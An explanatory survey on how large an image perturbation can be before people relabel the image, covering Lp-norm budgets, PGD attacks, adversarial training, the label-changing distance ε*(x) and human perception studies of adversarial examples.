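# How large an image perturbation must be before people give the image a different label

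## Perturbation budgets and the assumption that labels stay the same

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs, but a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make them return the wrong class while a person still sees the same object. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. This weakness matters wherever a machine acts on what a camera records. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the examples of a road-sign recogniser that misses a stop sign and a face-recognition system that fails to identify a person.

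Many groups have tried to build classifiers that resist image perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper behind a widely used public ranking of these classifiers, reports more than 3,000 papers on the subject. Comparing classifiers requires a limit on how far an attacker may alter each picture. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and write it ε (epsilon). The comparison is fair only if a picture altered within the budget still shows what it showed before. If people now see a dog in what used to be a picture of a cat, a classifier that returns "dog" has made no mistake.

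### Images as lists of numbers

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, for a colour image. Image files usually store each value as an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1, which is why perturbation budgets often appear as fractions like 8/255.

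Most of the experiments use a few public collections of images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which classifiers commonly process at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

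Write x for the original list and δ (delta) for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. The altered image is then x + δ. Three measures of the size of δ dominate the literature, where d is the number of values and δᵢ is the change to the i-th value:

- L0 = the number of entries δᵢ that are not zero
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- L-infinity = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

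L2 and L-infinity are both Lp norms, whose general formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm equals that entry's absolute value, which is L-infinity. L0 is not strictly a norm. For colour images, some L0 counts go by pixel and others by colour value. Sharif and colleagues describe L0 as a count of pixels, but their maximum for a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072, the number of values.

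### Converting a budget from one image size to another

An L-infinity budget sets the same limit on the change to each value, whatever the size of the image. The average change per value that an L2 budget allows depends on image size, so comparing L2 budgets from datasets with different image sizes is misleading unless they are converted first.

If each of the d values changes by the same amount a, the squared changes sum to d·a², so the L2 length of the change is a·√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is √3,072, or about 55.43. This is also the greatest possible L2 distance between two such images, since no value can change by more than 1. Changing every value by 8/255 (about 0.0314) gives an L2 length of about 1.74. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √150,528 is about 388, and the same change has a length of about 12.2. The larger image has 49 times as many values, so the L2 length is 7 times as large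 even though each value changes by the same amount.

Dividing an L2 length by √d gives the root mean square change, a kind of average change per value. An L2 length of 30 on a 224 by 224 colour image comes to 30/388, or 0.077, which is about 20/255 per value. The same length on a CIFAR-10 image comes to about 138/255 per value, more than half the range from black to white.

The root mean square doesn't show how the change is spread across the image. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 length of √3, or 1.73, almost exactly the same as a faint 8/255 change across an entire CIFAR-10 image. On the larger image, a length of 30 is enough to turn 300 of the 50,176 pixels from black to white, a patch about 17 pixels square. An L2 budget allows a faint change everywhere, a concentrated patch of the same length, or anything in between, whereas an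 L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out the patch.

### How an attack finds a perturbation

Random noise within a small budget rarely fools a good classifier. Attackers do better by using the loss from the network's training, L(θ, x, y), which is small when the network, with internal parameters θ (theta), gives a high score to class y for image x, and large otherwise. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To do this, attackers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss would change if each value in the image went up slightly.

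The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the L-infinity version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made central to the field, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, y is the correct class and α (alpha) is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by α. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 1, so the result is still an image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255, a random starting point inside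 the budget and ten steps. For an L2 budget, the attacker usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε.

This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses a wrong class c beforehand and lowers the loss for that class:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, c)) )

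The targeted attack differs from the untargeted one in the label used in the loss and the sign of the step. The untargeted attack moves the image away from "cat" without aiming for a particular label, while the targeted attack moves it towards a chosen label, such as "truck".

Neither form is certain to find the worst perturbation in the budget, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that PGD does about as well as any attack that relies on gradients, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

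### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

A defender can put the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those with L-infinity size at most ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image with a perturbation from S. E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D averages this loss over pairs of image and label from the data source D. The outer minimum is the training itself, which searches for parameters θ that make the average small. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the network on the attacked images with their original labels. This is called adversarial training, and models described as robust have usually been trained this way. The best networks in the 2017 paper kept more than 89%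 accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks tested.

Those percentages are robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the fraction of test images on which the classifier returns the correct class for every perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size, so evaluators run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper limit, since a better attack might cause more errors. To make results comparable, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones. The four are two variants of PGD with automatic step sizes, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a search that uses no gradients.

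Image classifiers are much less accurate under attack than on clean images. Croce and colleagues publish a list of models with their software, with entries up to 2024. In that list, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack, while the leading robust model scores 93.68% and 73.71%.

### The customary budgets

On MNIST the usual L-infinity budget is 0.3, meaning that each pixel can change by at most that much. Mądry's group used this limit in the *MNIST challenge*, a public contest to attack its digit classifier. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, which is so standard that the RobustBench leaderboard adds a note to models whose developers used 0.031 (about 7.9/255). Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, set the ImageNet budget at 4/255. They also rank CIFAR-10 models under an L2 budget of 0.5, which is about 2.3/255 per value when spread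 evenly, but they have no L2 ranking for ImageNet.

The last column below gives the L2 length of a perturbation that uses the whole L-infinity budget on every value.

| Images | Values per image | L-infinity budget | L2 length at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 greyscale | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
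| ImageNet, at the CIFAR-10 budget | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

The MNIST budget lets each value change by almost ten times as much as the CIFAR-10 budget does. A perturbation that uses the full MNIST budget is nearly five times as long in L2 as one that uses the full CIFAR-10 budget, even though an MNIST image has a quarter as many values.

### What the budgets take for granted

All of this assumes that for every test image x with human label y, and every perturbation δ of size at most ε, the image x + δ also has human label y. An image's human label is the class that a stated majority of human raters gives it.

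The assumption that labels stay the same covers every perturbation within the budget, so one exception is enough to break it for that image. A test in which people still recognise a thousand randomly perturbed cats would not prove it, because an attack does not choose perturbations at random. The assumption does not cover images outside the budget, many of which keep their label. Sharif and colleagues point to small photographs that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated, which still plainly showed a dog or a horse at L2 distances of at least 15.83 from the originals.

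The assumption that labels stay the same must also fail once the budget is large enough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square by setting all its values to 0.5. The assumption can therefore hold only for particular sizes of ε on particular images, and an ε of 0.3 on MNIST is already more than half the budget that makes all images identical.

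Researchers have been fairly open about assuming that labels stay the same. Croce and colleagues take their thresholds from earlier literature and write that these were chosen so that "the true label should stay the same" for each input of the kind the dataset contains. Mądry and colleagues choose the allowed set of perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and leave better notions of similarity to future work. Requiring similar appearance is stricter than requiring the same label. People will give two images the same label if they cannot see any difference between them, but they can also notice a grainy texture over a cat and still call it a cat. A budget can therefore exceed the detection threshold, the size at which people notice the perturbation, and still preserve the label.

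If a perturbation δ within the budget changes the label people would give an image x, adversarial training can teach the network the wrong label, because the training formula applies the original label y to x + δ. Sharif and colleagues raised this danger in 2018. Robust accuracy has the same problem, since it counts the network as wrong when it agrees with people about the changed image. Sharif and colleagues also note that a budget that permits label-changing images does not show that any given attack produces them, since the attack has other constraints and may find an image that keeps its label. For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

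Researchers still assume that perturbations within the budget leave the true label unchanged. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), an International Conference on Machine Learning paper on more efficient adversarial training, follows earlier work in using a budget of 8/255 for five of its six image collections. For the sixth, TissueMNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of human kidney cells, it cuts the budget to 3/255 to keep the perturbations imperceptible and avoid accidentally changing the true label. If every pixel changes by the full budget, this cut lowers the perturbation's L2 length from 0.88 to 0.33.

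The reasoning is sensible, and the authors acknowledge that 8/255 is not safe everywhere. It is less clear why they did not lower the budget for other datasets too. PathMNIST, a set of colour images of colorectal tissue, keeps 8/255, although they describe the classes in both medical sets as closer together than those of CIFAR-10. ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, also gets 8/255, twice the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. To support the choice, they cite the 2014 definition of adversarial examples as imperceptible changes, but no ratings by people. They also use the same lower budget for all 236,386 kidney-cell images, though Sharif and colleagues had suggested eight years earlier that each image might need its own threshold.

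## The distance to the nearest image that people would label differently

Each image could have its own threshold, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people put the image in another class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this quantity and calls it ε*(x). Several other quantities are similar, and a study with human raters can only give an upper bound on ε*(x).

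### A definition with a "garbage" answer

The definition starts from an idealised labeller, which papers in this field call an oracle and write O. Given any list of pixel values, O returns either one of the classes or a "garbage" answer, written ⊥, for pictures that fit no class. For an image x with label y, the label-changing distance is

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

ε*(x) is the distance from x to the nearest image that people would put in a class other than y. This distance depends on the norm, so the same photograph has different values of ε*(x) in L2 and L-infinity.

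Allowing a "garbage" answer can change ε*(x) considerably, as a toy problem shows in which distances can be calculated without raters. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) treats two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, as separate classes. Every point on the inner sphere is 0.3 from the nearest point on the outer one. If points between the spheres belong to no class, ε*(x) is 0.3 for every point on the inner sphere. If the labeller must always pick the nearer sphere, the label changes halfway and ε*(x) falls to 0.15.

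A budget below ε*(x) does not guarantee that the label stays the same, because the image may become unrecognisable first. For example, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. The square has lost its original label, but it cannot be used to measure ε*(x), since nobody would name a class for it.

### Four quantities that resemble it

| Quantity | Whose answer counts | Perturbations it covers | Compared with ε*(x) |
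|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing distance, ε*(x) | People naming the class | All | |
| Detection threshold | People judging whether anyone altered the image | The kinds an experimenter made | Usually smaller |
| Size at which average human accuracy falls | People naming the class, averaged over images | The kinds an experimenter made | No fixed relation for a single image |
| Model's smallest adversarial perturbation | The model | All | Smaller for ordinary models, sometimes larger for robust ones |
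| Distance to the nearest training image of another class | The dataset's labels | Differences between existing images | Never smaller, if the labels are right |

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 participants to look for the smallest perturbation that people notice. Each participant saw 50 pictures: ten photographs from a collection of bird photographs, each in its original form and with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For each picture, they judged whether it had been perturbed. People usually notice a perturbation before it is large enough to change the label they give, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, and a person who never saw the 3 might well find nothing wrong with the 5.

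Average human accuracy doesn't show how much images differ from one another. Suppose half of all answers are wrong at a budget of 10. Raters might be evenly split on every image, in which case no image has a clear new label. Or half the images might have a clear new label while the others clearly keep their original one, in which case ε*(x) is at most 10 for half the images.

The model's smallest adversarial perturbation is defined in the same way as ε*(x), with the model's answer in place of O. When it is smaller than ε*(x), some images change the model's answer but not people's, and these are called sensitivity-based adversarial examples. When it is larger, some images change people's answer but not the model's, and these are called invariance-based adversarial examples. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) similarly calls perturbations "oracle-invariant" if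 they keep the human label and "oracle-sensitive" if they change it.

### Distances between classes in real datasets

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each of four collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into a few broad classes.

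| Images | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Budget the researchers compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

On CIFAR-10, the smallest gap between images with different labels is about 54/255, almost seven times the budget. The MNIST comparison uses a budget of 0.1, a third of the customary 0.3. These gaps are not estimates of ε*(x), although a reader could easily mistake them for that.

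The distance from an image x to the nearest image of another class in a dataset is an upper bound on ε*(x), the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. It can be much larger than ε*(x), which is a minimum over all possible images, because a dataset contains very few of them. In MNIST, no two training digits with different labels are closer than 0.737, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the human label of 21 out of 100 test digits with automated perturbations of size 0.3. They point out that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large dataset of that kind might not contain the altered digits.

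Mixing two images of different classes equally can give a tighter upper bound on ε*(x). If the images are a distance D apart, the mixture lies D/2 from each. If people can name a class for the mixture, that class differs from the class of at least one original, so ε*(x) is at most D/2 for at least one of them. If people can't name a class for it, this argument gives no bound. For the closest such pair in the MNIST training set, D/2 is about 0.37.

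Yang and colleagues proved that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, then some classifier labels every image correctly and gives the same label to everything within r of it. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and returns the closest class. Anything within r of a cat image is at least r from every dog image, so the classifier labels it "cat". Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

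The proof is sound, but it counts an answer as right if it matches the original image's label. On MNIST the gap allows an r of about 0.368, and a classifier with that guarantee would still answer "3" after a change of 0.3 that makes people read the digit as a 5. So the theorem supports the conclusion only for budgets below ε*(x), which cannot be determined from the gaps. A separate limit, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured existing images, not every picture the classes contain. There may be dogs that look like cats, which curated datasets mostly leave out.

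### Why studies with raters give upper bounds

Nobody can compute ε*(x), because O stands for people and people can label only a limited number of images. Experimenters instead try some perturbations of x and ask raters to label the results. If the raters put x + δ in a new class, ε*(x) is at most ‖δ‖. If they keep the old class, a different perturbation of the same size could still change the label.

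Under the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, each of a photograph's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so up to 17^3,072 pictures lie within the budget, a number with about 3,780 digits. To show that ε*(x), the distance from photograph x to the nearest image people would label differently, is larger than 8/255, one would have to show that people would give each of these pictures the original label or consider it garbage.

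*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) shows how much the choice of perturbation matters. Using 224 by 224 colour images, the paper estimated that people's answers are robust to random noise up to an L2 length of about 30. Perturbations designed using the gradients of an ordinary network also had very little effect up to that length. When the gradients came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers at length 30 no longer matched the original class. An experimenter who had tried only the noise and the ordinary network could easily have concluded that ε*(x) was above 30 for most images.

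A better search can lower the estimated distance from an image to the nearest one that people would label differently, but cannot raise it, as long as the rule for counting a label change stays fixed. Gaziv and colleagues similarly call their results lower bounds on how much small perturbations can change human perception, because the models they searched with are imperfect copies of human vision. They leave open whether every image has a nearby image of another class.

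Even an upper bound on ε*(x) is only as reliable as the answers it is based on. Gaziv and colleagues required at least two raters per picture, which is enough for averages over many pictures. But two people's answers after a 200-millisecond glimpse are weak evidence about ε*(x) for any single picture.

### How the rule for counting answers changes the result

Raters disagree, so a study needs a rule that turns their answers into one label. Suppose a picture began as a 4, and of ten raters, five now say 9, four say 4 and one says 7. The label has changed to 9 if the rule takes the most common answer, but the picture has no label if the rule requires more than half of the raters, or 70%, to agree.

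In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), ten people labelled 500 altered digits, and the most common answer became the human label. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label change only when at least 70% of raters agreed on the same new digit, but they used the most common answer to choose which pictures to test models on. Any picture that passes the 70% rule also passes looser rules, so a stricter rule gives an ε*(x) that is at least as large, and often larger.

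The 70% rule also leaves some pictures without a consensus label. In one set of 100 altered digits, 55 gained a new label and 34 kept the old one, which should leave 11 without a consensus. The paper reports 18, so at least one of the three counts must be wrong.

The list of permitted answers matters as much as the threshold. Gaziv and colleagues gave raters nine buttons (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and no way to answer "none of these". Someone who recognises nothing still has to press one, and a blind guess misses the original class eight times out of nine (89%), which is almost exactly the 90% that the researchers report at length 30. The pictures may have come to look like other animals or may have become unrecognisable, and the 90% figure alone is consistent with both.

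The second experiment tested whether the images had taken on a new class or only become unrecognizable. This time each perturbation targeted a particular class. With perturbations of length 30, people chose the targeted class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Unrecognizable images would not produce that result, so many of the images did take on a new class. However, the 60% applies only to the targeted perturbations and can't be applied to the earlier 90%.

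In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs heavily while making sure that a network still classified them correctly, then showed them to five people who could choose one of the classes or "cannot tell". Of the 12 judgements at an L2 length of 16, or about 74/255 per value, 8% were right and 83% were "cannot tell", which works out to one right answer, ten of "cannot tell" and one wrong class.

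Almost none of these pictures shows a label change as Tramèr and colleagues define it. If the study had offered only class buttons, the ten "cannot tell" answers would have been guesses, mostly wrong, and the result would have looked like a label change. Borji calls the study a pilot, and his perturbations did not aim at another class, so the study gives little evidence of how small ε*(x) is on CIFAR-10. It does show how far a perturbation can remove a picture's label without giving it another.

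### Why one budget cannot prevent both kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues argue that pixel distance and human judgement don't line up, and that this puts a limit on what training within a budget can achieve. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every picture with the same label as x is closer to x than every picture with a different label. Their argument needs a failure of alignment at some image x, and it goes like this:

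1. Some perturbation δ_keep leaves the label of x as it was, and is larger than ε*(x).
2. Some perturbation δ_change, of size exactly ε*(x), gives x a new class. This is just the definition of ε*(x).
3. A trainer chooses a budget ε and succeeds completely, so that the model gives x and everything within ε of it the label y.
4. If ε is below ε*(x), then x + δ_keep lies outside the budget. Training has promised nothing about it, and the model may get it wrong although people still see y.
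5. If ε is ε*(x) or more, then x + δ_change lies inside the budget. The model answers y, and people see something else.

Only the error in step 5 is certain. In step 4, the model may be right on x + δ_keep, but the training doesn't ensure it. As the budget grows without limit, step 5 leads to a constant classifier, which Jacobsen and colleagues use as the extreme case. It returns the same class for every picture, so no perturbation can change its answer, even one that changes the correct label.

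The argument depends mainly on step 1, which is hard to deny for ordinary photographs. People give a photograph the same label even after a good deal of noise is added, but a small change confined to the object can lead them to label it differently. Similarly, *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes datasets of unaltered images in which the classes are well separated and yet an image can lie closer to one from another class than to those of its own.

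The argument is narrower than the phrase "fundamental tradeoff" suggests. It does not show that any budget in use is too large, because that depends on the value of ε*(x), which alignment does not determine. If 4/255 is below ε*(x) for every ImageNet photograph, robust training at 4/255 causes none of the errors in step 5. The argument also does not rule out a classifier that agrees with people everywhere, though such a classifier would have to learn from something besides a fixed distance around each image. Finally, the definition of alignment treats a garbage picture as having a different label, while ε*(x) excludes garbage. A distance can therefore be misaligned solely because unrecognisable pictures are close by, and then step 1 does not follow.

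### An aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. This suggests that looking for a better distance does not make the problem easier.

Someone with an aligned distance could classify every picture correctly using only one labelled picture per class, or ten in all for CIFAR-10. They would give each new picture the label of the closest of these reference pictures. Alignment guarantees that the reference picture with the right label is closer than the others, so the answer would always be correct.

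Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier f can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if f gives them the same class and 1 otherwise. Pictures with the same label are then always closer together than pictures with different labels.

The second half also shows that an aligned distance can be of little use. Under this one, a budget of one half allows any cat picture to be changed into any other, and the distance doesn't distinguish slight changes from large ones. Alignment is also a very demanding standard, because it requires any two cat pictures to be closer together than any cat picture and any dog picture. A test budget only needs pictures within ε of each test image to keep that image's label, and a distance could come much closer to this than L2 does without being aligned everywhere. So the lemma rules out a perfect distance but leaves open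 the search for better ones.

### Hard cases

Tramèr and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19. They also showed the same photograph with random noise of length 19 added, and it looks just like the original. In another example, they turned a hermit crab into a strawberry with a change of length 22. No raters judged these pictures, but few people would call the pineapple a goldfinch, so ε*(x) for the goldfinch photograph is at most 19. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise is harmless up to a length of about 30. If that holds for this photograph too, it is an instance of step 1.

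Tramèr and colleagues add that every dataset with small objects must have this problem, since covering a small object takes only a small L2 change. If replacing an object changes each colour value by about 0.25, a change to N pixels has an L2 length of 0.25 × √(3N). A length of 19 then covers about 1,900 pixels, a square 44 pixels wide. A length of 3, which Gaziv and colleagues mention as a common L2 budget for training robust ImageNet models, covers only 48 pixels, a square 7 pixels wide. At that budget, the problem arises only for objects that are barely visible. Under L-infinity, replacing a small object takes as large a change as replacing a large one, because each value still has to change by the same amount.

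Tramèr and colleagues also cite a perturbation of only 16/255 in L-infinity that makes a cat look like a shower curtain print. The image comes from *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018), which overlays the photograph with a computer-generated pattern of the kind that film and game artists use for textures. That paper presents the image as a mistake by the classifier and assumes that the right answer is still a cat. The classifier gave "shower curtain" a probability of 0.236 and "tabby" 0.157. It wasn't very sure of its answer, since its three cat classes had a combined probability of 0.354.

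The two papers interpret the same picture in opposite ways, and neither asked raters to label it. The picture is weak evidence that ε*(x) is 16/255 or less for that photograph. It also shows a gap in the definition, which gives every picture exactly one label. Someone could reasonably see a shower curtain with a cat printed on it, in which case both labels are right.

The definition of ε*(x) assumes that people agree with the dataset's label for the unaltered image. If they name a different class, ε*(x) is 0 because no perturbation is needed. If they can't name any class, the formula still gives a number, but there is no human label for a perturbation to change. How often this happens depends on the images. All of Tramèr and colleagues' raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered MNIST digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Borji's five participants were right on only 85% of unaltered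 CIFAR-10 photographs and chose "cannot tell" for 7%. Yang and colleagues found one SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels, so ε*(x) is 0 for at least one of the copies. They removed it before computing the gaps between classes. A study of ε*(x) needs a similar step, in which raters label each original under the same rule as the altered versions.

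## User studies of pixel distance: what people notice and what they answer

Researchers have run two kinds of user study on pixel distance. In detection studies, participants judge whether an image has been altered. In labelling studies, they say what the image shows, and only these answers can bound the label-changing distance ε*(x).

### Telling altered images from untouched ones

Timothy Redgrave and Adam Czajka ran the 330-person detection survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The photographs came from a pool of 1,000, five for each of 200 bird species, and were all 224 by 224 pixels. Before starting, each participant saw an unaltered photograph next to one perturbed at 8/255, then a second pair with a perturbation of 1/255, to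 show how hard the task could be. The perturbations came from attacks on either ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, two ordinary network designs.

People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. At 4/255 they recognised more than half of the altered photographs as altered, and at 8/255 more than 80%. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful, and that defenders should give more attention to small budgets. That follows if a human operator is watching for tampering, but it has no bearing on whether 8/255 is small enough for people to keep the same label.

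A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, which is how often people call an untouched image altered. Forty of each participant's 50 images were perturbed, so a person who answered "perturbed" every time would have had a 100% detection rate at every budget. Redgrave and Czajka chart the answers for untouched photographs alongside the others, but they base their discussion only on the detection rates. Each participant also saw the same bird five times and could compare the versions from memory.

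Two smaller studies found lower rates at the same budget. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), a paper on altering pictures so that image generators cannot learn to imitate their subject, volunteers tried to pick out the perturbed image. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that describe pictures in words, participants sorted 50 images, half of them perturbed with M-Attack-V2, into perturbed and clean.

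| Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs, 40 of 50 altered | more than half detected | over 80% detected | not tested |
| Picking out the perturbed image | no better than chance | 60.8% right | 88.3% right |
| M-Attack-V2, 25 of 50 altered | not tested | 27.4% detected | 42% detected |

The rows measure slightly different things. Someone asked to pick out the perturbed image will often be right by guessing, while someone shown a single image will probably call it clean if they see nothing wrong. Still, the results at 8/255 range from 27% to over 80%, which is too wide to support a single detection threshold. Differences between the attacks probably account for much of that range.

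The M-Attack-V2 paper reports a second test, in which ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to select those 20, but all 40 were perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. These rates rank the attacks by visibility and show that perturbations with the same budget can differ a great deal in how visible they are. They don't measure how many of the alterations people would notice unprompted, because everyone had to choose 20 of the 40 images, which forced the four rates to average 50%.

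### Where the change falls matters as much as its size

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any Lp norm could predict when people notice a change to an image. Their hypothesis was that, for some p, each image x has a threshold r(x), and an average person notices a perturbation exactly when its Lp size reaches r(x). This hypothesis is generous to the norms because the threshold can differ between images, though it cannot depend on the kind of perturbation.

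Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat at 299 by 299 pixels and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could look at again. Each person did this for ten kinds of perturbation on each photograph. Two kinds came from standard attacks on Inception V3, an image classifier. The other eight changed a chosen set of values, such as one red value, scattered dots, the area around the animal's eyes, a rectangle in the middle, or the whole image.

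In those eight, every affected value moved by the same amount a, upwards if it was dark and downwards if it was bright. If s values change, the size of the perturbation in any Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

This formula makes it possible to reject all the norms at once. If two perturbations of the same image change the same number of values s, their norms are equal only when a is equal, whatever p is. So if any of the norms predicted what people notice, people would notice both perturbations at the same strength a.

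People noticed smaller changes to the cat photograph when the changed red values were around the cat's eyes than when they were scattered. With 288 scattered red values, half of the participants had noticed the change by the time each value had moved by 62 levels out of 255. With 288 values around the eyes, half had noticed by 37 levels. In a statistical test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 1 in 100,000.

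Individual norms also predict poorly when people will notice a change. On the macaw, people noticed a PGD attack at a median L2 length of 4.1 (on the scale from 0 to 1) and a uniform change to the whole image at 17.3. These lengths are equivalent to changing every value by about 2/255 and 8.5/255. On the cat, people noticed a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels when its values had moved by 35 levels, but a square of 101 by 101 pixels after only 12 levels.

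Sen and colleagues recruited 68 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, and kept the 42 who passed all four hidden checks. In each check, heavy noise appeared suddenly at the twentieth step. The study used three photographs, a small sample, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every image.

Although no measure fit, the researchers also looked for the one that came closest. A perfect measure would give the same distance for every just noticeable change to a photograph, so they compared how much each measure's values varied. The L3 norm's values varied less than those of L1, L2 and L-infinity. Because the measures have different units, the researchers divided each distance by the original photograph's distance from a black image. Dividing by the average just noticeable distance instead might have changed the order, so the evidence that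 L3 is closest is weaker than the evidence against all the norms.

Participants had just seen the original and controlled the perturbation's strength themselves, which made small changes easier to notice than they would be for someone who sees only the altered image. The finding is also about when people notice a change, not when they give the image a different label. It therefore does not undermine ε*(x), which exists for every norm, however badly the norm matches perception. Sen and colleagues do rule out estimating a general detection threshold from one kind of perturbation.

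### Measures meant to follow perception

Sen and colleagues tested several alternatives to the norms, including structural similarity, or SSIM, which engineers developed to predict how bad compressed images look. SSIM compares two images window by window (7 by 7 pixels in this study) and averages the results. For one window it is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] · [(2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)] · [(κ + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)]

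Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the window in the two images, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the pixel values, and κ is the covariance between the two windows' pixel values, which is large when the windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure, and identical images score 1.

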